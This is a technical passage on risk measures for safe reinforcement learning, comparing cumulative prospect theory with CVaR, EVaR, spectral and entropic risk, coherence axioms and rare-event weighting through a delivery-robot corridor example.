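Lepel and Barakat prove the part that holds. Every distortion measure is a CPT value, apart from the sign, with the reference point at zero, a value function that takes outcomes at face value, and the two weighting functions

$$w^-(p) = g(p), \qquad w^+(p) = 1 - g(1-p).$$

In the second equation, the weight of losses determines the weight of gains. For CVaR at 5%, a gain that occurs in 90% of episodes gets no weight, because the worst 5% of episodes contain none of it. CPT extends the distortion family by weighting gains independently of losses and by adding a value function and a reference point. Its fitted curve for losses gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.454. A distortion measure with that curve would have to give a 50% chance of a gain a weight of 0.546, but CPT's fitted curve for gains gives it 0.421.

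A single distortion function $g$ can overweight both rare losses and rare gains by different amounts, because its slope near 0 sets the weight of the rarest losses and its slope near 1 sets the weight of the rarest gains. With slopes of 5 and 1.5, a 1% chance of the worst loss counts as 5% and a 1% chance of the best gain as 1.5%. Lepel and Barakat therefore overstate the difference when they write that no distortion measure can capture "extreme pessimism about rare losses and mild optimism about rare gains". However, the risk attitude of a distortion measure can't change when the same spread of outcomes shifts from gains to losses.

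They also list variance as a special case of CPT, without a proof. This can't be right for a fixed reference point and an increasing value function, because CPT then respects stochastic dominance. Mean-variance can violate it by ranking a free lottery ticket below no ticket when the penalty for added variance outweighs the expected gain.

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) is the harder test, because it is coherent. Like CVaR, it is the highest average cost that an opponent can produce by changing the probabilities, but with a different limit on the changes:

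$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_Q \big\{\, \mathbb{E}_Q[C] \,:\, \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) \le -\ln \alpha \,\big\}$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the changed distribution $Q$ differs from the original $P$. Ni argues that a limit on KL suits machine learning better than CVaR's limit, because researchers in the field already use KL to compare distributions. In the corridor at $\alpha = 80\%$, EVaR is 82.1, between the CVaR of 62.5 and the worst outcome of 100. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) proves that this ordering holds in general.

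Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, shows that EVaR is not a distortion measure. His proof uses costs that rise and fall together, for which any distortion measure of the total equals the sum of the measures of the parts. Suppose a trip through the corridor ends in one of three equally likely ways: no damage, a scrape that costs 100, or the same scrape followed by a jam that costs another 100. At $\alpha = 80\%$, the EVaR is 94.1 for the scrape cost alone and 66.1 for the jam cost. A distortion measure with those two values would give 160.2 for the total, but the EVaR of the total is 153.0.

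The gap arises because the opponent's best probabilities differ between the two costs. The opponent does best against the scrape cost by moving probability from undamaged trips equally to both kinds of damaged trip, and against the jam cost by moving probability only to the jams. It must use a single distribution against the total, and that distribution is not the best for either part.

CPT's value function and reference point don't let it reproduce EVaR either. The EVaR of a sure cost is that cost, so the value function must be linear. Adding a large enough constant to every cost puts all the outcomes on one side of any reference point, where CPT with a linear value function is again a distortion measure. Expectiles are a second counterexample. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that they too can be coherent without being additive for costs that rise and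 fall together.

| Criterion | Coherent | Distortion measure | Special case of CPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CVaR and other spectral measures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst outcome | Yes | Yes | Only if the weights may jump |
| Quantile (value-at-risk) | No | Yes | Only if the weights may jump |
| EVaR | Yes | No | No |
| Mean-variance | No | No | No |
| CPT, standard parameters | No | No | Yes |

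The exception probably matters little to a designer. Delbaen also finds the distortion measure closest to EVaR that never falls below it, and the CPT formula can express this measure. It gives the 160.2 in the example, so it is a slightly more cautious substitute for EVaR.

### Ceilings on CVaR and on spectral measures

In safe reinforcement learning, CVaR often appears as a constraint:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \beta$$

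Suppose again that the robot earns 10 for a prompt delivery through the corridor and 6 for a late one by the detour, and set the CVaR ceiling $\beta$ at 60. With a tail fraction of 5%, pushing through the corridor has a CVaR of 100, so the robot must take the detour. At 80% the CVaR is 62.5, which is still above the ceiling. At 90% it is 55.6, so both routes qualify and the robot pushes through for the larger reward. The robot took the detour at every tail fraction when CVaR was the objective, but when CVaR is a constraint, it does so only if the designer sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ strictly enough.

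The formula with the reserve $t$ makes such a ceiling easier to check. CVaR is the minimum of $t + \mathbb{E}[(C-t)^+]/\alpha$ over all $t$, so a policy meets the ceiling if this expression is at most $\beta$ for some $t$. If the expected overrun is exact, a bad choice of $t$ can lead us to reject a policy that meets the ceiling, but not to accept one that exceeds it.

A designer can also impose several ceilings at once, such as 60 on the worst tenth of episodes and 90 on the worst hundredth. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002) proposed this as a way to shape the whole distribution of profits and losses. Kim and colleagues put the ceiling on a spectral measure, which combines many tail fractions in one number. Their algorithm replaces the smooth spectrum with a step function of $M$ levels, equivalent to a weighted mixture of CVaRs, and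 gives each step its own reserve $t$. They prove that the resulting error is at most the largest possible episode cost times $\phi(1)/M$. With a largest cost of 100, the spectrum $2q$ and 20 levels, the error is at most 10.

Three papers from 2026 use spectral measures in other settings. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* applies them to language models that learn from human feedback, and uses stochastic dominance to control all spectral measures at once. If one policy's cost is no higher than another's at every quantile, it is no riskier under any spectral measure. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* applies spectral measures to planning and control without assuming a particular form for the distribution of costs. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* uses a nested spectral objective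 to train agents to hedge financial positions.

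## Which coherence axioms CPT breaks, and whether an agent needs them

The word "coherent" comes from finance, where regulators decide how much capital a bank must hold against possible losses. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four axioms for this calculation and used them to assess the rules of exchanges and American securities regulators. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit them with starting the axiomatic theory of risk measures expressed in money. For costs $C$ and $D$ and a risk measure $\rho$, the axioms are as follows.

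| Axiom | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $C \le D$ in every outcome, then $\rho(C) \le \rho(D)$ | A plan that never costs more is never riskier |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(C + m) = \rho(C) + m$ | A sure extra cost of 10 adds 10 to the risk |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\lambda C) = \lambda\,\rho(C)$ for $\lambda \ge 0$ | Doubling every cost doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(C + D) \le \rho(C) + \rho(D)$ | Two hazards together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |

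In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, replaced value-at-risk, an incoherent risk measure, with the coherent CVaR in its market risk guidelines. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) mention this change in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* as a sign of the coherence axioms' influence and argue that robots should obey the axioms too.

### What CPT keeps and what it breaks

The axioms have to be checked on CPT's certainty equivalent, written here as a cost, because the CPT value itself is not in units of cost.

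CPT satisfies monotonicity. If one policy does at least as well as another in every outcome, its chance of exceeding any given loss is no higher and its chance of exceeding any given gain is no lower. CPT's weighting functions and value function are all increasing, so the policy's CPT value is no lower either. Mean-variance, by contrast, can rank such a policy as riskier.

Positive homogeneity holds when the reference point is at zero cost and the power value function has the same exponent for gains and losses. It fails with any other fixed reference point. With the reference at a cost of 45, the certainty equivalent of pushing through the blocked corridor was 58.9, so the robot took the detour for 45. If the robot carries goods five times as valuable, pushing through costs 500 or 0 and the detour costs 225. The axiom requires a certainty equivalent of 294 for pushing through, but with the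 reference still at 45, CPT gives 219. This is less than the cost of the detour, so the robot pushes through.

Translation invariance fails even with the reference at zero. Suppose the customer pays a fee worth 50 for every delivery, whichever route the robot takes. Pushing through now means losing 50 or gaining 50, with equal probability, and its CPT value is

$$0.421 \times 50^{0.88} - 0.454 \times 2.25 \times 50^{0.88} = -18.8.$$

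The certainty equivalent is a cost of 11.2. Without the fee it was 40.8, so the axiom requires 40.8 − 50 = −9.2, a gain of about 9, but the sure saving of 50 lowered it by only about 30. The detour now yields a sure gain of 5, which is better than a cost of 11.2, so the robot takes the detour, whereas without the fee it pushed through. Here the failure makes the robot more careful, but only because the fee happened to turn one of the outcomes into a gain. If the designer moves the reference point up by 50 along with the fee, the certainty equivalent falls by exactly 50 and the robot pushes through again.

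Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the problem with an imagined Robot Certification Agency that makes a robot's owner deposit money before deployment to cover the costs the robot may incur. They define risk as the size of that deposit. Translation invariance implies $\rho(C - \rho(C)) = 0$, meaning that no risk remains once the owner has paid the deposit. An agency that used the CPT certainty equivalent would ask for 40.8. With that money set aside, pushing through leaves the owner 40.8 ahead or 59.2 behind. Under CPT, this gamble is equivalent to a sure cost of 16.2, so the agency would have to raise the deposit repeatedly.

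We can avoid the repeated demands by defining the risk as the smallest deposit that brings the CPT value up to zero. For pushing through, this deposit is 73.3, well above both the average cost of 50 and the detour's 45. With the same value function and weights, the robot now takes the detour, because the deposit turns the good outcome into a gain and loss aversion then applies. This version is translation invariant by construction. An insurance premium is also a sum of money charged for a risk. The mathematicians Kaluszka and Krzeszowiec derive premiums from CPT and study their properties, including translation invariance, scale invariance and additivity for independent risks.

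Subadditivity fails too, and the deposit does not repair it. Suppose a robot has two unreliable subsystems. Each fails in 90% of episodes, at a cost of 1, and at least one of them always fails, so both fail in 80% of episodes. Take the loss weights alone first, with costs at face value. Each subsystem has a risk of $w^-(0.9) = 0.775$, and the two add up to 1.55. For the pair, the first unit of cost is certain and the second has a probability of 80%, so the joint risk is

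$$w^-(1) + w^-(0.8) = 1 + 0.669 = 1.67.$$

The pair is therefore riskier than the sum of its parts. Adding the value function widens the gap, giving certainty equivalents of 1.66 for the pair and 1.50 for the parts combined. Both understate the true average cost of 1.8. With the deposit version, the figures are 1.88 and 1.85.

### Why the weighting curve has to be concave

The example works for a general reason. Let two faults each have probability $m$ and cost 1. If at least one occurs with probability $m + d$, then both occur with probability $m - d$, because the two probabilities always add up to $2m$. A distortion measure with curve $g$ gives the pair a risk of $g(m+d) + g(m-d)$ and the two separate faults a total of $2g(m)$. Subadditivity therefore requires

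$$g(m) \ge \frac{g(m-d) + g(m+d)}{2}$$

for every $m$ and $d$. For an increasing curve, this is just what it means to be concave. The subsystems above are the case $m = 0.9$ and $d = 0.1$.

The converse also holds, so a distortion measure is coherent exactly when its curve is concave. Distortion measures satisfy the other three axioms whatever the shape of the curve, so only subadditivity remains to be shown. If $t_1$ is the best reserve for one cost and $t_2$ is the best reserve for another, then $t_1 + t_2$ can serve as a reserve for their total. The overrun of the total is never larger than the two separate overruns together, so the CVaR of the total is at most the sum of the two CVaRs. Every concave curve is a weighted average of CVaR curves, and a weighted average of subadditive measures is subadditive.

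The inverse-S curve violates subadditivity because of its steeper upper part, which begins at a probability of about 45% in the fitted curve for losses. If a robot's total cost is zero in at least 55% of episodes, every probability in the calculation lies on the concave part of the curve, and the loss weights are subadditive. A designer concerned only with a rare crash would therefore not encounter this failure, but it would affect one who is tracking scrapes, delays and battery wear, because some of these occur in almost every episode.

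The value function causes a smaller violation that does affect rare events. Suppose 2% of trips end in a scrape that costs 100, and half of those also end in a jam that costs another 100. Under CPT, the certainty equivalents are 4.27 for the scrape and 2.55 for the jam, which total 6.83 when added before rounding, but the certainty equivalent of the combined cost is 6.95. The gap comes from diminishing sensitivity. It makes a cost of 200 count for less than two costs of 100, but converting CPT values back into costs more than reverses that reduction. The combined figure is only about 2% above the total, which is unlikely to change many decisions.

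### Every criterion against the four axioms

One more criterion belongs in the comparison. Entropic risk, which control engineers have long used, is

$$\rho_\theta(C) = \frac{1}{\theta} \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta C}\big],$$

where a larger $\theta$ means more aversion to high costs.

| Criterion | Monotone | Translation invariant | Positively homogeneous | Subadditive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
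| CVaR and other spectral measures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EVaR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst average over a fixed set of models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantile (value-at-risk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Entropic risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean plus a multiple of the variance | No | Yes | No | No |
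| CPT's loss weights alone, as a distortion measure | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CPT deposit, reference at zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CPT certainty equivalent, reference at zero | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CPT certainty equivalent, any other fixed reference | Yes | No | No | No |

Majumdar and Pavone publish a similar table that wrongly lists mean-variance as failing translation invariance. Adding 10 to every cost raises the mean by 10 and leaves the variance unchanged.

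They also ask for two further axioms. Law invariance means that costs with the same distribution carry the same risk. Comonotone additivity means that when two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their total is the sum of their risks, since neither can offset the other. EVaR fails comonotone additivity, as the earlier example of the scrape and the jam showed. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are the weighted averages of CVaRs at different tail fractions, ranging from the average cost to the worst outcome, so an engineer who accepts the whole argument only has to choose the weights.

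The average cost passes every test in the table, so coherence alone doesn't make an agent cautious. A criterion can also fail a test without being reckless, as the CPT deposit of 73.3 shows. The axioms therefore have to be justified by what each one does for the people who design and certify the agent.

### Safety margins and the unit of harm

Translation invariance makes safety margins easy to use. If a policy's CVaR is 72 and the limit is 60, an engineer knows that removing a cost of 12 from every episode, perhaps by replacing a part that always wears out, will bring the policy within the limit. Under CPT the engineer would have to recalculate, and the answer would depend on the reference point. Translation invariance therefore seems an advantage for anyone who has to negotiate a limit with a regulator.

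The deposit interpretation of translation invariance assumes that costs are amounts of money, which Majumdar and Pavone state openly as their starting point. A deposit can pay for a dented door but can't undo an injury, and it is not obvious what a sure saving of 12 means when the costs are broken bones. Many safe reinforcement learning tasks count collisions or unsafe steps. Adding a constant to such a count is valid arithmetic, but the deposit interpretation no longer supports the axiom.

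A sure loss can also be a good reason to change one's attitude to risk. Suppose a robot measures cost as energy use and has a battery with 100 units of charge. One route uses 30 or 70 units with equal probability, and another always uses 55. The first uses 5 fewer units on average, but if the robot has already spent 40 units, that route has a 50% chance of running out of charge. A criterion that is translation invariant in energy ranks the routes the same way before and after this loss, because the 40 units add the same constant to both totals. An agent that minimises average energy picks the first route in both cases, and one that minimises CVaR at 5% always picks the second.

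The remedy is to make the cost measure harm, with a large cost for being stranded and a small one for the energy used to get there. Translation invariance is then reasonable again, but only if the designer has already decided how bad each total is, a judgment that was supposed to be left to the risk measure. Majumdar and Pavone warn that shaping costs to obtain risk aversion can become "cost function hacking", but their own approach also needs some cost shaping.

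### Scale, convex measures and expected utility

Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity by treating the scaling of costs as a change of units. If a robot's costs are recorded in cents instead of dollars, every number is a hundred times larger, so the measured risk should be too.

That is true, but it does not establish the axiom. The parameter $\theta$ in entropic risk has its own unit, so a designer who switches from dollars to cents must divide it by 100, and entropic risk then passes the test. CPT also passes if the designer converts the reference point. The axiom forbids something else, which is treating a real increase in harm as more or less than proportional. A software fault that stops ten delivery robots in a hospital at once may well be more than ten times as bad as a fault that stops one, because when only one stops, the other nine can cover for it.

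Objections like this led Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied, among others, to define convex risk measures in 2002. These keep monotonicity and translation invariance but replace the other two axioms with a single condition:

$$\rho\big(\lambda C + (1-\lambda) D\big) \le \lambda\,\rho(C) + (1-\lambda)\,\rho(D) \qquad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Splitting a fixed activity between two hazards is then never riskier than the weighted average of their risks, but scaling up a single hazard may raise the risk more than proportionally. Every coherent measure is convex, and so is entropic risk. With $\theta = 0.01$, pushing through the corridor has an entropic risk of 62.0. If both costs double, the risk rises to 143.4, whereas proportional scaling would give 124.0.

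Without homogeneity, a risk measure tuned on small costs can become far more cautious when costs are large. With the same $\theta$, a one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 10,000 has an entropic risk of about 8,600, against 0.2 for CVaR at 5%. Entropic risk is close to the worst-case cost once the stakes are large compared with $1/\theta$, so an agent whose $\theta$ was tuned on minor accidents can stop moving when it first meets a serious hazard.

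CPT also fails the weaker axioms that define convex risk measures. Prashanth and Fu describe it as neither coherent nor convex, and the two subsystems are an example. Half of their combined cost has a certainty equivalent of 0.83, but convexity would require it to be at most 0.75, the certainty equivalent of each subsystem's cost alone.

Expected utility poses a harder problem for anyone who treats coherence as a test of rationality. Consider an agent that minimises the average of the squared cost. Its certainty equivalent for pushing through is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 100^2} = 70.7$. Under translation invariance, adding a sure cost of 50 should raise this to 120.7, but it rises only to 111.8. Only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy translation invariance, and homogeneity excludes the exponential ones, so the average cost is the only coherent expected-utility criterion. It would be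 odd to call every other expected-utility agent irrational, since expected utility is the standard theory of rational choice.

CVaR breaks the independence axiom of expected utility, which requires that mixing each of two options with the same third option not reverse their order. With a tail fraction of 10%, a sure cost of 45 has a CVaR of 45 and a 5% chance of a cost of 100 has a CVaR of 50, so the sure cost is better. If half of all trips meet no obstacle and cost nothing, the first option still has a CVaR of 45, but the second now costs 100 on only 2.5% of trips. Its CVaR falls to 25, which reverses the order. Each theory breaks the other's axioms, so breaking an axiom counts against CPT only to the extent that the axiom is useful.

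### Risk budgets that add

Subadditivity is probably the most useful of the four axioms for safety engineering. Suppose one team is responsible for a robot's arm and another for its wheels, and the whole system's CVaR must be at most 50. The manager can give the arm a CVaR budget of 30 and the wheels a budget of 20. If both teams stay within budget, the CVaR of the total cost is at most 50 however the two kinds of failure interact, so neither team needs to know about the other's work.

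Quantiles do not allow this. Let the arm and the wheels each have an independent 4% chance of a failure that costs 100. The 95% quantile is 0 for each, so both teams can report no risk. But at least one failure occurs in 7.8% of episodes, and the 95% quantile of the total is 100. CVaR at 5% is 80 for each part and 103 for the total, which is below the parts' sum of 160. The CPT total is also below the sum of its parts, at 12.2 compared with 7.1 for each part, because the failures are rare. The pair of subsystems that broke a CPT budget almost always failed.

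If capital requirements are based on a risk measure that isn't subadditive, a bank can lower its total requirement by splitting into subsidiaries. Similarly, a robotics team could lower its reported risk by recording one kind of damage under two headings.

Majumdar and Pavone question subadditivity for a different reason. They interpret it as encouraging diversification, since one robot can make up for another's failure, but they doubt that this interpretation fits every application. Their example is a humanoid robot whose cost is the sum of a penalty for leaning and a penalty for looking away from its target. The robot can't perform the two tasks separately, so the sum of the separate risks doesn't describe any situation that could occur. They ask whether low-level control should drop both subadditivity and comonotone additivity.

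That doubt applies to much of reinforcement learning. An agent in a simulator usually receives one total cost per episode, and the training algorithm estimates the risk of that total directly, without combining the risks of its parts. Subadditivity matters when separate groups certify components, when an operator adds robots to a fleet, or when someone has to bound the risk of a combination that nobody has simulated.

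Majumdar and Pavone use an example to show a pitfall of risk measures that lack subadditivity, but a measure can avoid that pitfall without being subadditive. They compare a plan that costs 1, 2 or 3 with one that costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, where the last outcome has a probability of 20% in both. At a tail fraction of 30%, value-at-risk is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises it picks the second. Value-at-risk fails here because it ignores the size of the worst costs. CPT's loss weights also lack subadditivity, but they rank the two plans correctly because they give the ten billion a weight of 0.257.

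### A worst case over alternative models

The last argument for coherence comes from a theorem. On a finite set of outcomes, a measure satisfies the four axioms exactly when it can be written as

$$\rho(C) = \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[C]$$

for some closed, convex set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions, which Majumdar and Pavone call the risk envelope. Artzner and colleagues had made the same point in the language of regulators when they showed that methods built on scenarios can produce every coherent measure. This is the dual representation. A coherent agent acts as if an opponent could choose the least favourable model from a fixed list. It is easy to see why such an agent is subadditive. Against a total cost the opponent must choose one model, but against the separate costs it may choose a different model for each.

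The corridor has only two outcomes, so the list is a range of probabilities for the bad one, and the upper end of that range determines the certainty equivalent. For CVaR at 80% the range ends at 62.5%, so if testing suggests a 50% chance of damage but the true figure is 60%, the robot has already allowed for the error. Convex measures have a similar form in which the opponent incurs a penalty for moving away from the original model. With entropic risk at $\theta = 0.01$, the opponent raises the chance of damage to 73.1%, which gives an average cost of 73.1. Subtracting the penalty of 11.1 gives the 62.0 calculated above.

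This property is attractive for a robot whose model is always slightly wrong. However, CVaR's list depends on the tail fraction and not on the evidence, so it has little to do with what the designer is unsure about. Ten test runs and ten million test runs that both suggest 50% lead to the same upper limit of 62.5%. A designer who has good data can choose the range directly, as in a robust Markov decision process, and the result is still coherent.

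CPT with its fitted curves has no such representation. Its certainty equivalent of 40.8 for pushing through equals the average cost under a model in which the chance of damage is 40.8%, lower than the 50% the robot was given. No worst case over a list that includes the original model could be that low. Majumdar and Pavone suggest that designers might choose among their recommended measures by learning which one best explains how people judge risk in a given application. None of those measures would fit for a gamble like this one, because the median student's figure was $42 and they all give $50 or more.

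## Rare catastrophes under inverse-S weighting

In the corridor, CPT weighted a 50% chance of damage as if it were 41%, which made the robot bolder than one that minimises average cost. Safety engineers often worry more about disasters that happen once in ten thousand or a million episodes, and the inverse-S curve inflates probabilities that small. In *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) argue for human-like risk attitudes partly because people account for rare but consequential events, and an agent that does the same might avoid catastrophes in unfamiliar settings. However, they say that probability weighting "may have played a small role" in their own robot's better results, which they credit mainly to the value function.

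### How much a rare event counts

For a very small probability $p$, the denominator of the Tversky-Kahneman weighting function is almost 1. With the 1992 parameter for losses, this leaves

$$w^-(p) \approx p^{0.69}, \qquad \frac{w^-(p)}{p} \approx p^{-0.31}.$$

The second expression is the overweighting ratio, which is an event's decision weight divided by its probability. It doubles whenever the event becomes about nine times rarer, and it has no upper limit. The full formula gives a ratio of 4.0 for a 1% event, 8.4 for a 0.1% event and 72 for a one-in-a-million event.

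CVaR at 5% multiplies the probability of any disaster rarer than 5% by 20. CPT's loss curve gives a disaster more weight than CVaR does only if the disaster is rarer than about 1 in 16,000.

A rare event must also be extreme to be overweighted, because CPT weights cumulative probabilities. Suppose an accident happens in 1% of episodes, but 40% of episodes end in something worse. The accident's decision weight is $w^-(0.41) - w^-(0.40) = 0.0063$, less than its probability of 0.01.

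### The discount on large losses

The value function works against the weighting curve, since each further unit of loss counts for less than the one before. Prashanth and colleagues illustrate human choice with a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars against a sure dollar. They note that people usually prefer the long shot when the money is a gain and the sure dollar when it is a loss. For the loss, the CPT value of the gamble is

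$$w^-(10^{-6})\,v(-10^6) = 0.0000724 \times (-2.25 \times 190{,}546) = -31.1.$$

The sure cost $c$ with the same value satisfies $2.25\,c^{0.88} = 31.1$, so the certainty equivalent is 19.7. The expected cost is 1, and CVaR at 5% is 20. The weighting curve multiplies the probability by 72, but the value function removes most of that increase, so the agent is about as cautious as it would be under CVaR at 5%.

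For any cost $L$ with a small probability $p$, the loss multiplier cancels and the certainty equivalent is

$$c = L\,\big(w^-(p)\big)^{1/0.88} \approx L\,p^{0.784}.$$

The table applies this to five gambles, all with an expected cost of 1 and with the reference point at zero cost.

| Chance of disaster | Cost | Overweighting ratio of CPT's loss curve | CPT certainty equivalent | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
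| 1 in 100 | 100 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 17 | 7.3 | 20 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 72 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 617 | 88 | 20 |

CPT is stricter than CVaR at 5% only for disasters rarer than about 1 in 1.06 million. A designer can make CVaR stricter by lowering the tail fraction. At 1%, CVaR multiplies the probability of a rare disaster by 100, and CPT gives the disaster more weight only if its probability is below about 1 in 1.8 billion. For accidents that a robotics team might see in testing, with chances between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, CPT gives more weight than the expected value does but much less than CVaR at 5%.

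The figures for the rarest events are also extrapolations. Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonably good fit for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the smallest chance they tested was 1%. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14. The fitted parameters predict equivalent sure losses of $5.11 and $10.22. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

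Two weighting curves that nearly agree on ordinary gambles can differ greatly on catastrophes. Prelec's function with $\eta = 0.65$ gives a 50% chance almost the same weight as the Tversky-Kahneman loss curve, and a 5% chance a weight of 0.130 instead of 0.111. But it gives a one-in-a-million chance a weight about 4,000 times its probability, which raises the certainty equivalent in the million-dollar example from 19.7 to about 1,900 dollars. A designer who picks one of these formulas for convenience can therefore change the value placed on a catastrophe by a factor of nearly a hundred, and the 1992 data can't determine which formula is right.

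### The proportional hazards transform

A coherent risk measure can overweight rare events without an upper limit. One example is the proportional hazards transform, the distortion risk measure with $g(p) = p^r$, where $r$ lies between 0 and 1. Wang uses it to set insurance premiums in *Implementation of Proportional Hazards Transforms in Ratemaking*. For a cost $L$ with probability $p$, the premium before expenses is $L\,p^r$. Because $g$ is concave for every $r$ in this range, the measure satisfies all four coherence axioms.

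Setting $r = 0.69$ reproduces CPT's loss curve for rare events and leaves out the value function. A one-in-a-million chance of a cost of 1,000,000 then has a certainty equivalent of

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times (10^{-6})^{0.69} = 72.4,$$

compared with 19.7 under CPT. The two criteria differ even more on likely events, because $p^{0.69}$ lies above $p$ everywhere between 0 and 1. In the corridor, the transform gives pushing through a certainty equivalent of 62.0, so the robot takes the detour.

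Unbounded overweighting, in both the transform and CPT, can make the measured risk infinite even when the average cost is finite. This happens if the chance of very high costs falls slowly enough. In one of Wang's examples, the chance that a loss exceeds $u$ is $b^2/(b+u)^2$. The average loss is $b$, but the transform gives $b/(2r-1)$, which is $2.6b$ at $r = 0.69$ and infinite at $r = 0.5$ or below. If two plans both have infinite risk, an agent can't use the measure to choose sensibly between them. CVaR at 5% of a nonnegative cost never exceeds 20 times the average, so it is finite whenever the average is.

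### Likely disasters and long shots

The inverse-S curve is less helpful to a safety engineer at higher probabilities. CPT's loss weight falls below the true probability when a disaster is more than about 38% likely. With the value function included, the certainty equivalent of a single possible cost falls below its expected value when the cost is more than about 24% likely.

CPT therefore makes a robot treat a 90% chance of a cost of 100 as a sure cost of 74.8. This makes the robot too bold, since it would choose a gamble that costs 90 on average over a sure cost of 80. The median student showed the same pattern and considered a 90% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $155. CVaR at 5% also responds poorly to changes in the probability of a likely disaster, but it makes the agent too careful, since it gives a 10% chance of a cost of 100 the same value as a certain cost of 100.

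CPT can overweight or underweight the same hazard, depending on how long an episode lasts. Suppose each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash and a fleet makes a million trips a year. If the designer treats each trip as an episode, CPT gives a crash 72 times the weight of its actual probability. If the designer treats the whole year as one episode, the probability of at least one crash is 0.63, and CPT gives that event a weight of only 0.54.

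Tversky and Kahneman use the overweighting of small probabilities to explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. An agent that maximises a CPT value over returns shows both tendencies. It gives a 0.1% chance of a return of 1,000 a weight of 0.0145, more than 14 times the probability. The gamble's certainty equivalent is 8.1, so the agent would choose it over a sure return of 8, even though it returns only 1 on average.

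We might expect loss aversion to keep this attraction in check. It does so for moderately rare events, but the 1992 parameters inflate rare gains more than rare losses. Consider a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 1,000,000, an equal chance of losing 1,000,000, and otherwise no effect. The gain contributes

$$0.0002187 \times 190{,}546 = 41.7$$

to the CPT value, while the loss contributes −31.1. The total is positive, so the agent prefers this plan to doing nothing. The same happens with any pair of equal gains and losses whose chances are each below about 1 in 26,000. At 1 in 10,000 the agent still refuses.

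This result again depends on extrapolating curves far beyond the probabilities that the students saw, and a designer could avoid it by using the same curve for gains and losses. The agent would still favor rare gains that come without an equally rare loss. A designer can prevent that by applying CPT only to a separate total of harm, in which no outcome counts as a windfall, but the agent would still underweight likely disasters.

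### Rare events learned from experience

Tversky and Kahneman's students read the odds of each gamble on a computer screen. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) found in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that people who learn the odds by sampling outcomes often behave differently. In their study, 100 students in Haifa made a set of choices between two options. Half of the students read the outcomes and probabilities. The others could click on two buttons as often as they liked to draw sample outcomes, before choosing one button for a draw that counted towards their pay.

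One problem offered a sure loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32 points. Among the students who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, as expected if people overweight a rare loss. Only 28% of those who had sampled the outcomes chose it, even though the gamble had the higher average loss. Each group had only 25 students per problem, but the difference was in the predicted direction in all six problems and statistically significant in five.

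The students who sampled stopped early, after a median of 15 draws across the two buttons. A person who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of a bad outcome has a 48% chance of never seeing it. On average across the problems, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Students chose the option with a rare bad event 92% of the time when they had seen the event less often than expected, but only 50% of the time when they had seen it at least as often as expected.

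Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, describe more than a decade of research showing that this difference, known as the description-experience gap, is systematic. Researchers mainly dispute its cause. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report a suggestion by Fox and Hadar that sampling error explains the gap. On that view, people may overweight the probabilities they estimate, as prospect theory predicts, but small samples have made those estimates too low.

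*Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* cites many studies in which the gap between the two kinds of decision remained after researchers had excluded sampling error. This suggests that sampling error isn't the whole explanation, and that people may not have a single attitude to rare events that an agent with more data could copy without the error. The remaining gap doesn't prove that experience reverses the weighting curve, however. *Experience and rationality under risk* points out that the original finding concerned people's choices, which can differ without a CPT curve that underweights rare events.

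Catastrophes are extreme as well as rare, and people tend to give extra weight to extreme outcomes they have experienced. In the experiment in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people underweighted rare outcomes less when those outcomes were also extreme, but rarity had a considerably larger effect than extremity. The outcomes in such experiments are small sums or points, so the results may be a poor guide to how people respond to a fatal accident they have witnessed.

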